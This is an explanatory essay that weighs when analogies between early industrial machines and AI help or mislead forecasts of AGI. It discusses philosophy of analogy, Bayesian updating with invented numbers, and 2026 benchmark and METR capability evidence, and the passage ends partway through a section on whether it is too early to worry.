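# Comparing Future AI with Early Industrial Technology: When Historical Analogies Help Forecasting and When They Mislead

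## How does an argument from an old technology to a new one work?

People trying to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often look back at machines of the industrial revolution, such as the steam engine, the power loom, the railway and the electric motor. Economists use these cases to estimate how quickly firms will adopt AI and what will happen to workers. Other writers use them in the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. According to one argument, worrying about AGI now is like worrying about superhuman biology in the early days of steam. These are all arguments by analogy. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle and can say a fair amount about what makes one weak, though they have found no mechanical test for a good one.

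A few industrial dates recur in these comparisons. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. In 1769 James Watt patented the separate condenser, which let an engine do the same work with far less coal. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines, which were light enough to put on wheels. Trevithick ran one on rails in 1804. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 and the Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920.

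### The parts of an analogy

An analogy uses a familiar case, called the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, called the target. For example, someone might argue that AI relates to human thought roughly as the steam engine related to animal muscle. Here the steam engine and animal muscle are the source, and AI and human thought are the target. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines the term as one system of relations that holds across two sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike.

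The British philosopher Mary Hesse set out such comparisons in two columns in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, in which someone compares the Earth (the source) with the Moon (the target) to consider whether people live on the Moon. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, such as both bodies being spherical. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the Moon having none. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, which here include having people. An argument by analogy picks one of these features and concludes that the target has it too.

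Filled in for steam and AI, the columns might look like this:

| | Steam engine and animal muscle (source) | AI and human thought (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Does work that horses and people used to do | Does work that only people used to do |
| Positive analogy | Beat the horse first at particular tasks, such as pumping | Beat people first at particular tasks, such as chess |
| Negative analogy | Every engine yields one thing, mechanical power | A single system can translate, write software and answer legal questions |
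| Negative analogy | A workshop has to make and fit each new engine | A copy of a finished system costs little |
| Neutral analogy | Never came to match the horse's whole range | Unknown |

The last row matters most in the dispute over AGI. An engine could outpull any team of horses, but it could not graze, heal, breed or pick its way up a hillside. This is narrow superiority, in which a machine outdoes people or animals at particular tasks without matching their whole range of abilities. Someone who expects AI to be superior only in this narrow way is copying the bottom left cell into the bottom right.

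Hesse separated two kinds of relation in such a table. Horizontal relations run across a row and are similarities or differences between features. Vertical relations run down a column and connect one fact about the engine with another, usually as cause and effect. She required the vertical relations to be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense" and required that no essential part of them be missing from the target. An argument that AI will have the same outcome as steam therefore depends on what caused steam's outcome.

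### Why a long list of likenesses can support nothing

It is easy to add similarities to the positive analogy. Steam engines and AI data centres both consume a great deal of energy and use cooling water. Both drew speculative money and alarmed workers whose trades they threatened. In both cases, builders found out what worked long before scientists could explain why. None of these five further similarities has any evident bearing on whether AI will stay narrow.

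Logic textbooks tend to teach that more similarities make a stronger analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates a weakness of this rule with an argument that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that they too held living things. But these similarities don't establish whether having a moon or turning on an axis has anything to do with life.

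Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, built his account of analogy around this gap. He requires the source to show a clear connection between the features it shares with the target and the outcome that the argument carries over. He also requires that no critical difference would stop the same connection from holding in the target. For technology, this means that the shared features must be the ones that produced the outcome. A difference that would stop the connection from holding is a disanalogy, and the other differences in the table do not weaken the argument.

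Which differences count as disanalogies depends on the conclusion. If the conclusion is that AI will spread slowly because steam did, the low cost of copying software is a serious disanalogy, since steam spread slowly partly because people had to build each engine, haul it to the site and keep it running. The engine's single output hardly matters here. But if the conclusion is that AI will never match the whole range of human thought, the single output matters most and copying costs are irrelevant. On one account, engines stayed narrow because making them more powerful or economical brought them no closer to abilities such as healing or breeding. That explanation does not carry over to an AI system that already handles many unrelated tasks. On another account, engines stayed narrow because buyers had no use for such abilities. The question for AI is then whether anyone will pay for breadth,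 and several companies say they are trying to build AGI. These replies remove the support that the steam engine seemed to give to the view that AGI will not arrive, though neither proves that it will.

An extra similarity can weaken an argument from analogy if the shared feature works against the conclusion. The encyclopedia's example is a 1993 argument for life on Mars based on microbes that thrive in frozen Antarctic lakes. The microbes live there despite the cold, so the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate for life than present-day Mars, even though present-day Mars is more like Antarctica. Similarly, Newcomen's engine spread despite wasting most of the heat in its coal. If AI also turns out to be wasteful, it will resemble the engine more closely, but its spread will be, if anything, less likely.

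A list of similarities can sometimes lead to a correct prediction. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, which is why Bartha, unlike Hesse, accepts a strong correlation as a basis for analogy. But Franklin could propose a test, and ended his list with "Let the experiment be made," whereas a forecaster writing about AI decades ahead has no such experiment to run.

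### The fact that carries the inference

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton doubts that general rules for analogy can work. Each proposed rule has allowed bad arguments, each repair has needed another, and no law of nature ensures that things alike in some respects are alike in others. In his view, each inference is justified by a particular fact about the world that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy.

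Norton's clearest illustration is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight on the lunar surface, and watched them grow and merge with it. Peaks on the Earth catch the morning sun in the same way, but the argument would work without them. As Norton points out, a face turning towards a lantern would have served as well, since the tip of the nose lights up first. The conclusion depends on a shared mechanism, the casting of shadows by straight rays of light, rather than on the Moon's resemblance to the Earth. If straight rays of sunlight make the shadows on the Moon, the bright points must be high ground, and the geometry of triangles gives a fairly good estimate of the height of the tallest, about four miles.

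Without such a fact, a close resemblance can mislead able people for a long time. Heat passes from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid runs downhill, and scientists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries inferred that heat, like a fluid, is never used up. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work, as happens in every steam engine. The earlier scientists lacked a measurement, and a warning against false analogies would not have helped them.

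An analogy can also be right about one thing and wrong about another. Physicists in the 1930s pictured the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension while the electric charge of its protons pushed it apart. In this model, a nucleus splits once the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For common uranium the figure is 92² ÷ 238, or roughly 36, which is close enough to the limit to explain why uranium is prone to fission. But the model predicted the nucleus's excited energy levels badly, which physicists found out by testing each prediction separately. Comparisons between steam and AI need to be tested the same way, because a good match on the pace of adoption would be little evidence of the limits of what AI can do.

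Steam and AI seem to share at least one fact of the kind Norton wants: buyers switch to a machine when it does the same work for less than people or animals cost. Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Watt's engine burned less, which made steam worth buying in places where coal cost more. Because this fact is about buyers more than about steam engines, it supports expecting AI to take over tasks where its work is as good and the total cost, including checking the results, is lower. Anyone can test that expectation by measuring those costs task by task, but it gives no basis for forecasts about AGI.

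Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, objects to Norton's standard because people often discover the shared fact only by pursuing the analogy, so it cannot be their reason for starting. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. Mathematicians who know this reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, before they have the general theorem that covers both. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists searched the light of hydrogen for whole-number ratios with no independent reason to think that glowing atoms behave like tuning forks. The idea was worth investigating, even though it failed.

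This disagreement rests on two meanings of "plausible". The word can mean that an idea deserves investigation, or that it is to some degree probable. Bartha is persuasive about the first meaning, but forecasts need the second, and for them Norton's stricter demand seems the better guide. Until someone can name the fact that steam and AI share, the comparison gives a reason to look into a possibility but very little help in estimating its probability.

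### Predicting, advising and supplying a concept

People can use an analogy with the steam engine to predict an outcome, give advice or borrow a concept. Someone might predict that AI will take decades to spread, as steam engines did, or urge governments to inspect AI systems because they came to inspect boilers. Borrowing a concept doesn't require a belief that the two histories will be alike. Watt rated his engines in horsepower, comparing them with the horses they replaced, and a researcher could similarly rate AI against human labour.

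*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much likeness each use of an analogy needs. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the literature does not require the two technologies to be alike in these ways. Some authors borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Other authors draw warnings from events such as the Soviet Union's rejection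 of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one reading, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, which suggests that rivals will not accept an AI treaty that does the same. A third group cites the bold schemes of the 1940s to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously before.

Hatz contrasts borrowing a concept with copying a policy outright, for example by founding an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A concept needs only to fit the thing it describes, but copying a policy requires close similarity between the two fields. Most of the reviewed analyses stress how much nuclear technology and AI differ, since inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software. The review does not discuss prediction separately, but its reasoning extends to prediction fairly directly, because a forecast,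 like a copied policy, works only if the causes that operated in the old technology also operate in the new one.

Advice drawn from a historical analogy often contains a forecast. Hatz counts among the cautionary lessons an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that developers should not put off safety work until just before they have powerful AI, since key ideas would leak at a rate similar to that of the wartime programmes. This claim about leaks is a prediction, and it depends on the causes of leakage being alike in both cases. The review records how scholars use the nuclear comparison but does not test whether their lessons were sound, and some of those scholars concede that they are reasoning from a sample of one.

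### From one case to many

A single analogy is a sample of one, so forecasters usually collect more cases. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the reference class and set aside the details of the case itself. Experiments can test how accurate these forecasts are compared with those from a single analogy.

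Suppose the reference class is machines that took over the work of muscle: the water wheel, the windmill, the steam engine, the electric motor and the petrol engine. None of the five came to do everything an animal can do, so the base rate is zero. Because five cases are a small sample, we can instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. This gives the next machine a one in seven chance. This estimate still depends on the five cases being independent, but the machines share much of their engineering.

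A forecast about AI depends more on which class of technologies the forecaster compares it with than on the arithmetic that follows. AI can be classed with early industrial engines, but it also belongs with machines that process information, such as the mechanical calculator, the punched-card tabulator and the programmable computer, each of which could do a wider range of work than the one before. Comparison with the engines suggests that AI will stay limited to a narrow range of work, while comparison with the information machines suggests that the range will keep widening. To choose between them, a forecaster has to explain what kept the engines narrow and whether the same cause applies to AI.

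## Is worrying about AGI now like worrying about superhuman biology in the age of steam?

People who compare AGI with superhuman biology usually do it in one sentence and leave the listener to supply the argument. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. By about 1800, machines outdid people and animals at some kinds of physical work, such as pumping water and driving mills.
2. Someone at the time could have inferred that machines would soon do everything that living things do, and worried about it.
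3. That worry would have been a mistake.
4. AI now outdoes people at some kinds of mental work, and people infer from this that AGI is coming and worry about it.
5. Whatever made the earlier worry a mistake also holds for AI.
6. Therefore, worrying about AGI now is a mistake.

Premise 4 describes only some of the people who worry about AGI. Others base their worry on investment in AI or trends in test scores, or think that even a small chance of disaster justifies some work. But the main problem is that premise 5 has no content until someone explains why the earlier worry would have been a mistake.

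The phrase "superhuman biology" is also ambiguous. It could mean organisms engineered to be stronger, healthier or cleverer than any human. The route to those ran through breeding, microscopes, chemistry and genetics, so watching steam engines would not have helped anyone predict them. The phrase could instead mean machines with all the powers of living things, which feed, repair and reproduce themselves. This second meaning makes the better argument, because an engine is a machine and did some of the work of animals. It is also closer to what people imagined at the time, since the English novelist Samuel Butler was writing about machines as a new form of life by 1863.

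Given that meaning, the worry could have been a mistake for at least three reasons, and each makes the comparison a different argument.

| Reading | Age of steam (source) | AI now (target) | Why the worry would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Engines outdid muscle long ago, yet no machine matches an animal's whole range | AI outdoes people at many mental tasks, but has yet to match a person's whole range | The general machine is a very long way off |
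| Futility | Nobody in 1780 had the cell theory or genetics | Nobody has an agreed theory of general intelligence | Nobody can prepare without the missing science |
| Relevance | Machines changed the world without becoming organisms | AI may change the world without becoming AGI | The important effects come from narrower machines |

### Distance

Most people who make the comparison probably mean that AGI is a long way off. The record since 1800 supports the steam-age half of the comparison, because machines still can't do much of what animals do. An airliner flies faster than any bird, but it cannot feed itself, mend a wing or lay an egg. Robots have improved a great deal. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that one of Google DeepMind's robot systems sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, which is useful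 but covers only one job in a car factory.

Computing's own history of machines that outperform people at narrow tasks is better evidence about AI than steam is. The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *Ways to think about AGI* that calculators do superhuman arithmetic and databases have superhuman memory, but neither can do anything else. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. He was wrong, and Evans describes several waves of such excitement since 1946 that each ended in disappointment. Evans also warns against relying too heavily on this record, because earlier experts' mistakes are a reason to hesitate but do not show that today's experts are mistaken.

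AISafety.info, an educational website, draws the opposite lesson from the same machines. It points to bulldozers that are stronger than people and aeroplanes that are faster, and suggests that machines can eventually outdo people at general problem-solving too. This is compatible with AGI being far off, since "eventually" could mean centuries. The two arguments differ over what intelligence is. The bulldozer is a reasonable precedent if intelligence is like strength, a single quantity that a machine can have more of, but machines' failure so far to match any animal is a better one if intelligence is more like being alive, a bundle of abilities that need not arrive together.

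The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is a bundle of abilities that vary along many separate scales, rather than a single one. But AI could still acquire those abilities gradually. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects to treating "narrow" and "general" AI as two different kinds of thing. He suggests that people who do this see ordinary algorithms on one side and a mysterious true intelligence on the other, and decide that nobody need worry until some genius discovers the secret. If generality comes in degrees, there may be no such discovery to wait for.

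### What narrow superiority does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the distance reading more exact. The forecaster starts with odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | AGI near) ÷ P(evidence | AGI far)

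The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives within twenty years ("near") and an 80% chance that it arrives later or never ("far"). The odds of "near" are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The evidence is that machines outdo people at some mental tasks. If AGI is near, we would almost certainly see this already, so the forecaster gives the evidence a probability of 0.95. If AGI is far, the evidence is still likely, because calculators and chess programs need no general intelligence, so the forecaster gives it 0.80. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. This raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.30, and the probability from 20% to 23%.

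A forecaster who believes that machines rarely beat people at such tasks unless AGI is close might use 0.24 instead of 0.80. The likelihood ratio then becomes roughly 4, and the same evidence raises the probability from 20% to about 50%. The steam engine is evidence against that belief. Engines far outdid muscle at particular jobs while machines with the full powers of an animal were still more than two centuries away, so 0.24 looks much too low. Replacing it with 0.80 lowers the forecaster's probability from 50% to 23%.

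But narrow superiority would lower the probability below the original 20% only if it were less likely when AGI is near than when it is far, and it is hard to see why it would be. The comparison with steam therefore weakens one argument for near AGI without showing that AGI is far. A forecaster who reached 20% (or 60%) on other grounds has no reason to lower that estimate because of the steam engine.

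### Futility

On the futility reading, any precautions taken in 1780 to prepare for machines that reproduce would probably have been useless, however far off the machines were, because no one could yet have said what reproduction involves. Biologists didn't propose the cell theory until the late 1830s, and most scientists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 work on heredity until 1900.

The analogy partly fits AI. Evans contrasts AGI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had theories of gravity and rockets and knew how far away the Moon was. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what general intelligence is or why large language models work as well as they do, and they don't know how much further there is to go. Evans concludes that even experts are making an intuitive judgement when they say AGI is close or distant.

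People in 1780 had no early self-reproducing machine to study, but researchers now have AI systems that they can question, retrain, take apart and test for dangerous abilities. Some of what they learn may carry over to more general systems. Lacking a theory also rules out only some preparations, since people made steam safer before they understood it. Denis Papin needed to know only that closed vessels burst when he fitted a safety valve to his pressure cooker around 1680, well over a century before anyone had a science of thermodynamics.

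Futility is an odd reason to feel reassured. If AGI were ten years away and nobody could prepare for it, that would be worse news than if preparation were possible. This reading of the comparison supports the conclusion that worrying won't help, but people who repeat the comparison tend to go from there to the different conclusion that there is nothing to worry about.

### Relevance

Machines transformed the world without being able to graze or breed as animals do. *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (Weber, 2021) describes an ordinary morning with an electric alarm, machine-made coffee in a machine-washed cup, and cereal harvested by a semi-autonomous combine. A contributor to *Can there be machine super intelligence without it being life altering*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, adds that some machines are thousands or even millions of times better than muscle, yet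 a person from 1740 could probably adapt to life today. By analogy, AI may take over most mental tasks one at a time, and it may never matter much when a single system can do them all.

This is a good reason to pay attention to AI that falls short of AGI. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricted a model named GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser. A model with that ability can do serious damage if misused, even if it cannot run a business or raise a child. The relevance reading therefore gives little reason to relax. Someone in 1780 who feared that machines would upend ordinary life would have been right, even if they had imagined the wrong kind of machine.

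People stayed in charge of the industrial economy partly because engines could do so little for themselves. *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints a passage by George Eliot in which a character offers the reassurance that each new machine needs human skill to build and feed it. AGI, by definition, could supply most of that skill. Industrial history suggests that narrow machines can change the world while people keep control of them, but it has no example of what happens when the machines are general.

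### A closer comparison: synthetic bacteria

Comparing AI with synthetic life avoids some of these problems, since people building synthetic life are trying to match an organism. *Bioanchors 2*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong subtitled "Electric Bacilli", is the closest modern version of the steam comparison. It proposes that human minds are to AGI as natural bacteria are to synthetic bacteria. To count as a synthetic bacterium, an organism would have to be built from scratch, largely independently of natural bacteria, and it would have to grow, divide, repair itself, avoid toxins and predators, and evolve to suit new surroundings.

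The steam-age analogy is a reply to more familiar pictures of AI progress: AI as a child who gets two years older every year, an employee who earns more responsibility, or a student whose marks keep improving. These pictures leave out the possibility that AGI requires a large body of ideas that nobody has found yet. A bacterium's genome holds such a body of ideas. Evolution produced it through a vast number of trials, and reading the DNA letter by letter is not enough to design a different bacterium on the same principles. Some of the genome is surely redundant or accidental, so a designer would have less to work out than evolution did, but nobody can tell beforehand which parts are dispensable.

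Two experiments show how progress in such a field can mislead. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, produced a "synthetic cell" whose genome its researchers had made by joining chemically assembled pieces of DNA. In 2016 they made another after deleting much of the DNA, and it had the smallest genome of any self-replicating organism. Both cells were alive, but the researchers had copied the genes from nature, so the cells' success was little evidence that anyone could design a set of genes. The author thinks that language models are in a similar position. They can write programs, for some tasks at least, but this may be a poor guide to how close anyone is to designing a mind.

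Test scores are therefore hard to interpret. In an imaginary exchange in the post, someone presses a sceptic to name something that synthetic life cannot do, and the sceptic suggests processing fructose. A few months later somebody puts enzymes into a blob of oil, the blob processes fructose, and the sceptic is accused of moving the goalposts for refusing to call it alive. A comment under the post gives a real example. Scholars once said that using tools set humans apart from animals. When chimpanzees turned out to use tools, the scholars switched to making tools, and then to using tools to make other tools. Each proposed difference failed, although humans plainly are a different kind of animal. The commenter argues that people notice the next difference only after someone has removed the most obvious one.

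That is a fair defence of changing one's mind, but a sceptic who can always find another missing feature holds a view that no result can count against. The same comment also includes an opposite case. Europeans might have thought writing was essential to a civilisation, but the Incas ran a large, well-organised society without it. Similarly, an AI system might do most intellectual work while lacking something people now consider essential to thought.

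The claim about copying is easier to check, because a model that can only copy should fail where there is nothing to copy. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which had no human proof to copy. If this result holds up, it suggests that the comparison with the Venter cells understates what language models can do, at least in mathematics, where a proof can be checked step by step. It is much weaker evidence about work whose answers are hard to verify.

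The author makes modest claims for the analogy. The author sees "no good reason" to expect a deeply correct analogy for AGI to exist, and doesn't know of one. One flaw in this analogy is that scientists understand genomes better than minds. The author thinks someone might announce true synthetic life next year, though probably not, or it might take 20 or 50 years or more. The author doesn't use any of this to dismiss concern about AI. The post opens with a warning that AGI would kill everyone and that the people building it should stop, so the author is evidently very worried about AGI even though it may be far away.

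### Can an algorithm do what an organism does?

Jaeger (2023) makes a much stronger claim in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He argues that algorithms and organisms differ in kind, so true AGI is "extremely unlikely" in the current framework of AI research. The steam comparison otherwise lacks a shared cause, but if Jaeger is right, engines and AI systems would both fall short of what living things can do because both are machines, and more power or data would not help.

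Jaeger defines general intelligence by seven abilities, and argues that programmers can properly formalise only reasoning, problem-solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one knows. He emphasises goals most. A living cell makes its own components and keeps itself going, which biologists call autopoiesis, so it has a goal, staying alive, that nobody gave it. An algorithm's objectives come from its designers, users and data. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm lacks agency because it has no goals of its own, and that it therefore lacks general intelligence.

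Jaeger adds that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in an organism the two are inseparable. He also says that organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and it is often unclear what the problem is, while an algorithm operates in a small world made up entirely of explicit data. He predicts that if anyone does create AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

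One reply is that this definition is stricter than what most people who worry about AGI have in mind. They mean a system that can do the intellectual work people do, and such a system could take all its goals from its owners. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may beat people at specific tasks and calls the result mimicry. But a system that mimicked a competent chemist, lawyer and programmer would affect those professions in much the same way as a genuine intellect would. It might also be more dangerous with some owners, since it would have no goals of its own that could lead it to refuse their orders.

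A critic can also question whether intelligence requires self-manufacture. Bacteria make their own parts and set their own goals in Jaeger's sense but cannot do algebra, while software can do algebra without doing either. This shows that a good deal of mental work does not require being alive, though it does not prove that software can acquire the whole range of mental abilities.

*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives a historical reply. It recalls the vitalists, who doubted that inanimate matter could ever do what living matter does. Chemists later synthesised substances that had previously come only from living things. The parallel with Jaeger is imperfect, because he accepts that organisms consist of ordinary chemicals and obey ordinary physics, and argues that their organisation is what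 sets them apart. Even after the vitalists were proved wrong, it took a long time for anyone to come near making a synthetic organism. Their mistake is a reason to be wary of calling something impossible, but it helps little in predicting when it will happen.

### Money, learning and speed

Matthew Boulton and James Watt charged mine owners a share of the value of the coal their engines saved, which gave them a strong incentive to save coal but no reason to build engines that could heal. AI companies have a broader goal. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people may later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Brockman has an obvious interest in saying so, but his remark shows that OpenAI is trying to sell AGI.

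Funding a goal doesn't make it achievable, and general intelligence may just be very hard to build. AI researchers have been aiming for it since the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, and Minsky was one of them when he made his forecast.

The way people build AI systems is a more important difference. An engineer who wanted an engine to do something new had to design a mechanism for it. Developers of language models train one system on enormous amounts of text and other data, and it learns abilities that nobody designed individually. The bacteria post contains a reasonable objection to making too much of this. Biologists can use phage-assisted continuous evolution to breed better proteins automatically, and the results are sometimes better than what human designers produce. But they cannot simply give it the goal "make synthetic life", because the method needs a result that it can select for.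 Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a score, has a similar limitation and works best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

AI can also help to build its successors. Engines did this to some extent, by draining the mines that supplied their coal and driving the lathes that cut their parts, so the difference is one of degree, though it may be large. The best outside attempt so far to measure AI's contribution is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the 11-week investigation. Since October 2025, scores on a combined capability index for models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate,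 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still controlled the work. The conclusion needs some caution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How general are the systems of 2026?

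The distance reading assumes that AI's superiority is narrow, as the steam engine's was. That was true of chess programs, but it describes recent language models poorly. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee of the research organisation Epoch AI, breaks down the scores of leading models by subject. Astra has the highest overall score, 166 on an index that combines many tests. It set a record of 170 in mathematics and scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra's scores are uneven, but it is at or near the top in both fields.

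Coping with something unfamiliar is a harder test of generality. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, calibrates the games on human volunteers, who can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives results for Astra with two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

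| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Memory accounts for most of the gap between the columns. OpenAI had noticed the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled once the company turned on two settings for retaining its reasoning and compressing its history. The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies because, as Live Science notes, rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter. The higher figure seems more relevant for judging what Astra can do, since people also use their memory when they solve puzzles.

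These results bear on Jaeger's argument that algorithms cannot create new representations of what they know or cope with ill-defined problems. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Jaeger could answer that the games are still a small world, and ARC Prize partly agrees. According to Live Science, its organisers say that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because closed and deterministic puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of real life. But if Jaeger went further and called any such behaviour mimicry, whatever its range, he would no longer be forecasting what AI systems will be able to do.

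Evans wrote, in the early years of ChatGPT, that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line to where they meet. METR has since made a similar chart for software tasks. It times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes about half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly these horizons rose. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

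Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The test set contains few very long tasks, METR often has to guess how long people would need for them, and the best models now complete nearly everything in the set. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The original chart also covered tidy technical tasks, so it measured depth in one field more than breadth.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), addresses both problems by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continuing exponential gains on some abilities and much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found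 none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests on everyday work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the METR chart implies, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Naam's evidence covers two companies over a few months, but it fits the other findings. Current systems are broad in a way that engines never were, but they are still unreliable at work that is hard to check.

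A forecaster can add this evidence to the earlier example, again with invented numbers. After allowing for narrow superiority, the odds of near AGI were 0.30, or 23%. Suppose that a system as broad as Astra is three times as likely to exist by now if AGI is near as if it is far. The odds rise to 0.89 and the probability to 47%. Then suppose that the failures on open-ended work have a probability of 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.9 if it is far. The odds fall to 0.49 and the probability to 33%. Someone who expects better training to fix these failures within a few years might use 0.8 instead of 0.5, which gives 44%. METR's tasks should help show which figure is more accurate, because if models began to design evaluations that METR's researchers wanted to use, there would be much less reason to lower the probability for failures on open-ended work.

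## Can it be too early to worry about a technology?

A forecaster can give AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving within twenty years and still think it is too early to work on its dangers. Several prominent researchers have argued that it is too early by comparing AI with another technology at a stage when worrying about it would have been absurd. Their argument is about timing and doesn't require doubting that AGI will come.

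### Mars, jet engines and a campfire

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. He compares fear of hostile AI with fear of overpopulation on Mars. He seems to have first made the comparison in *The case against killer robots*, an interview with the news site Fusion that is now online at Splinter. Robohub's repost (2015) dates the interview to no later than 27 February 2015. Hundreds of years from now, Ng said, people may have settled Mars and be dying of its pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if it ever did. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him repeating the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, and Stanford's business school quotes it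 again the next year (Stanford GSB, 2017).

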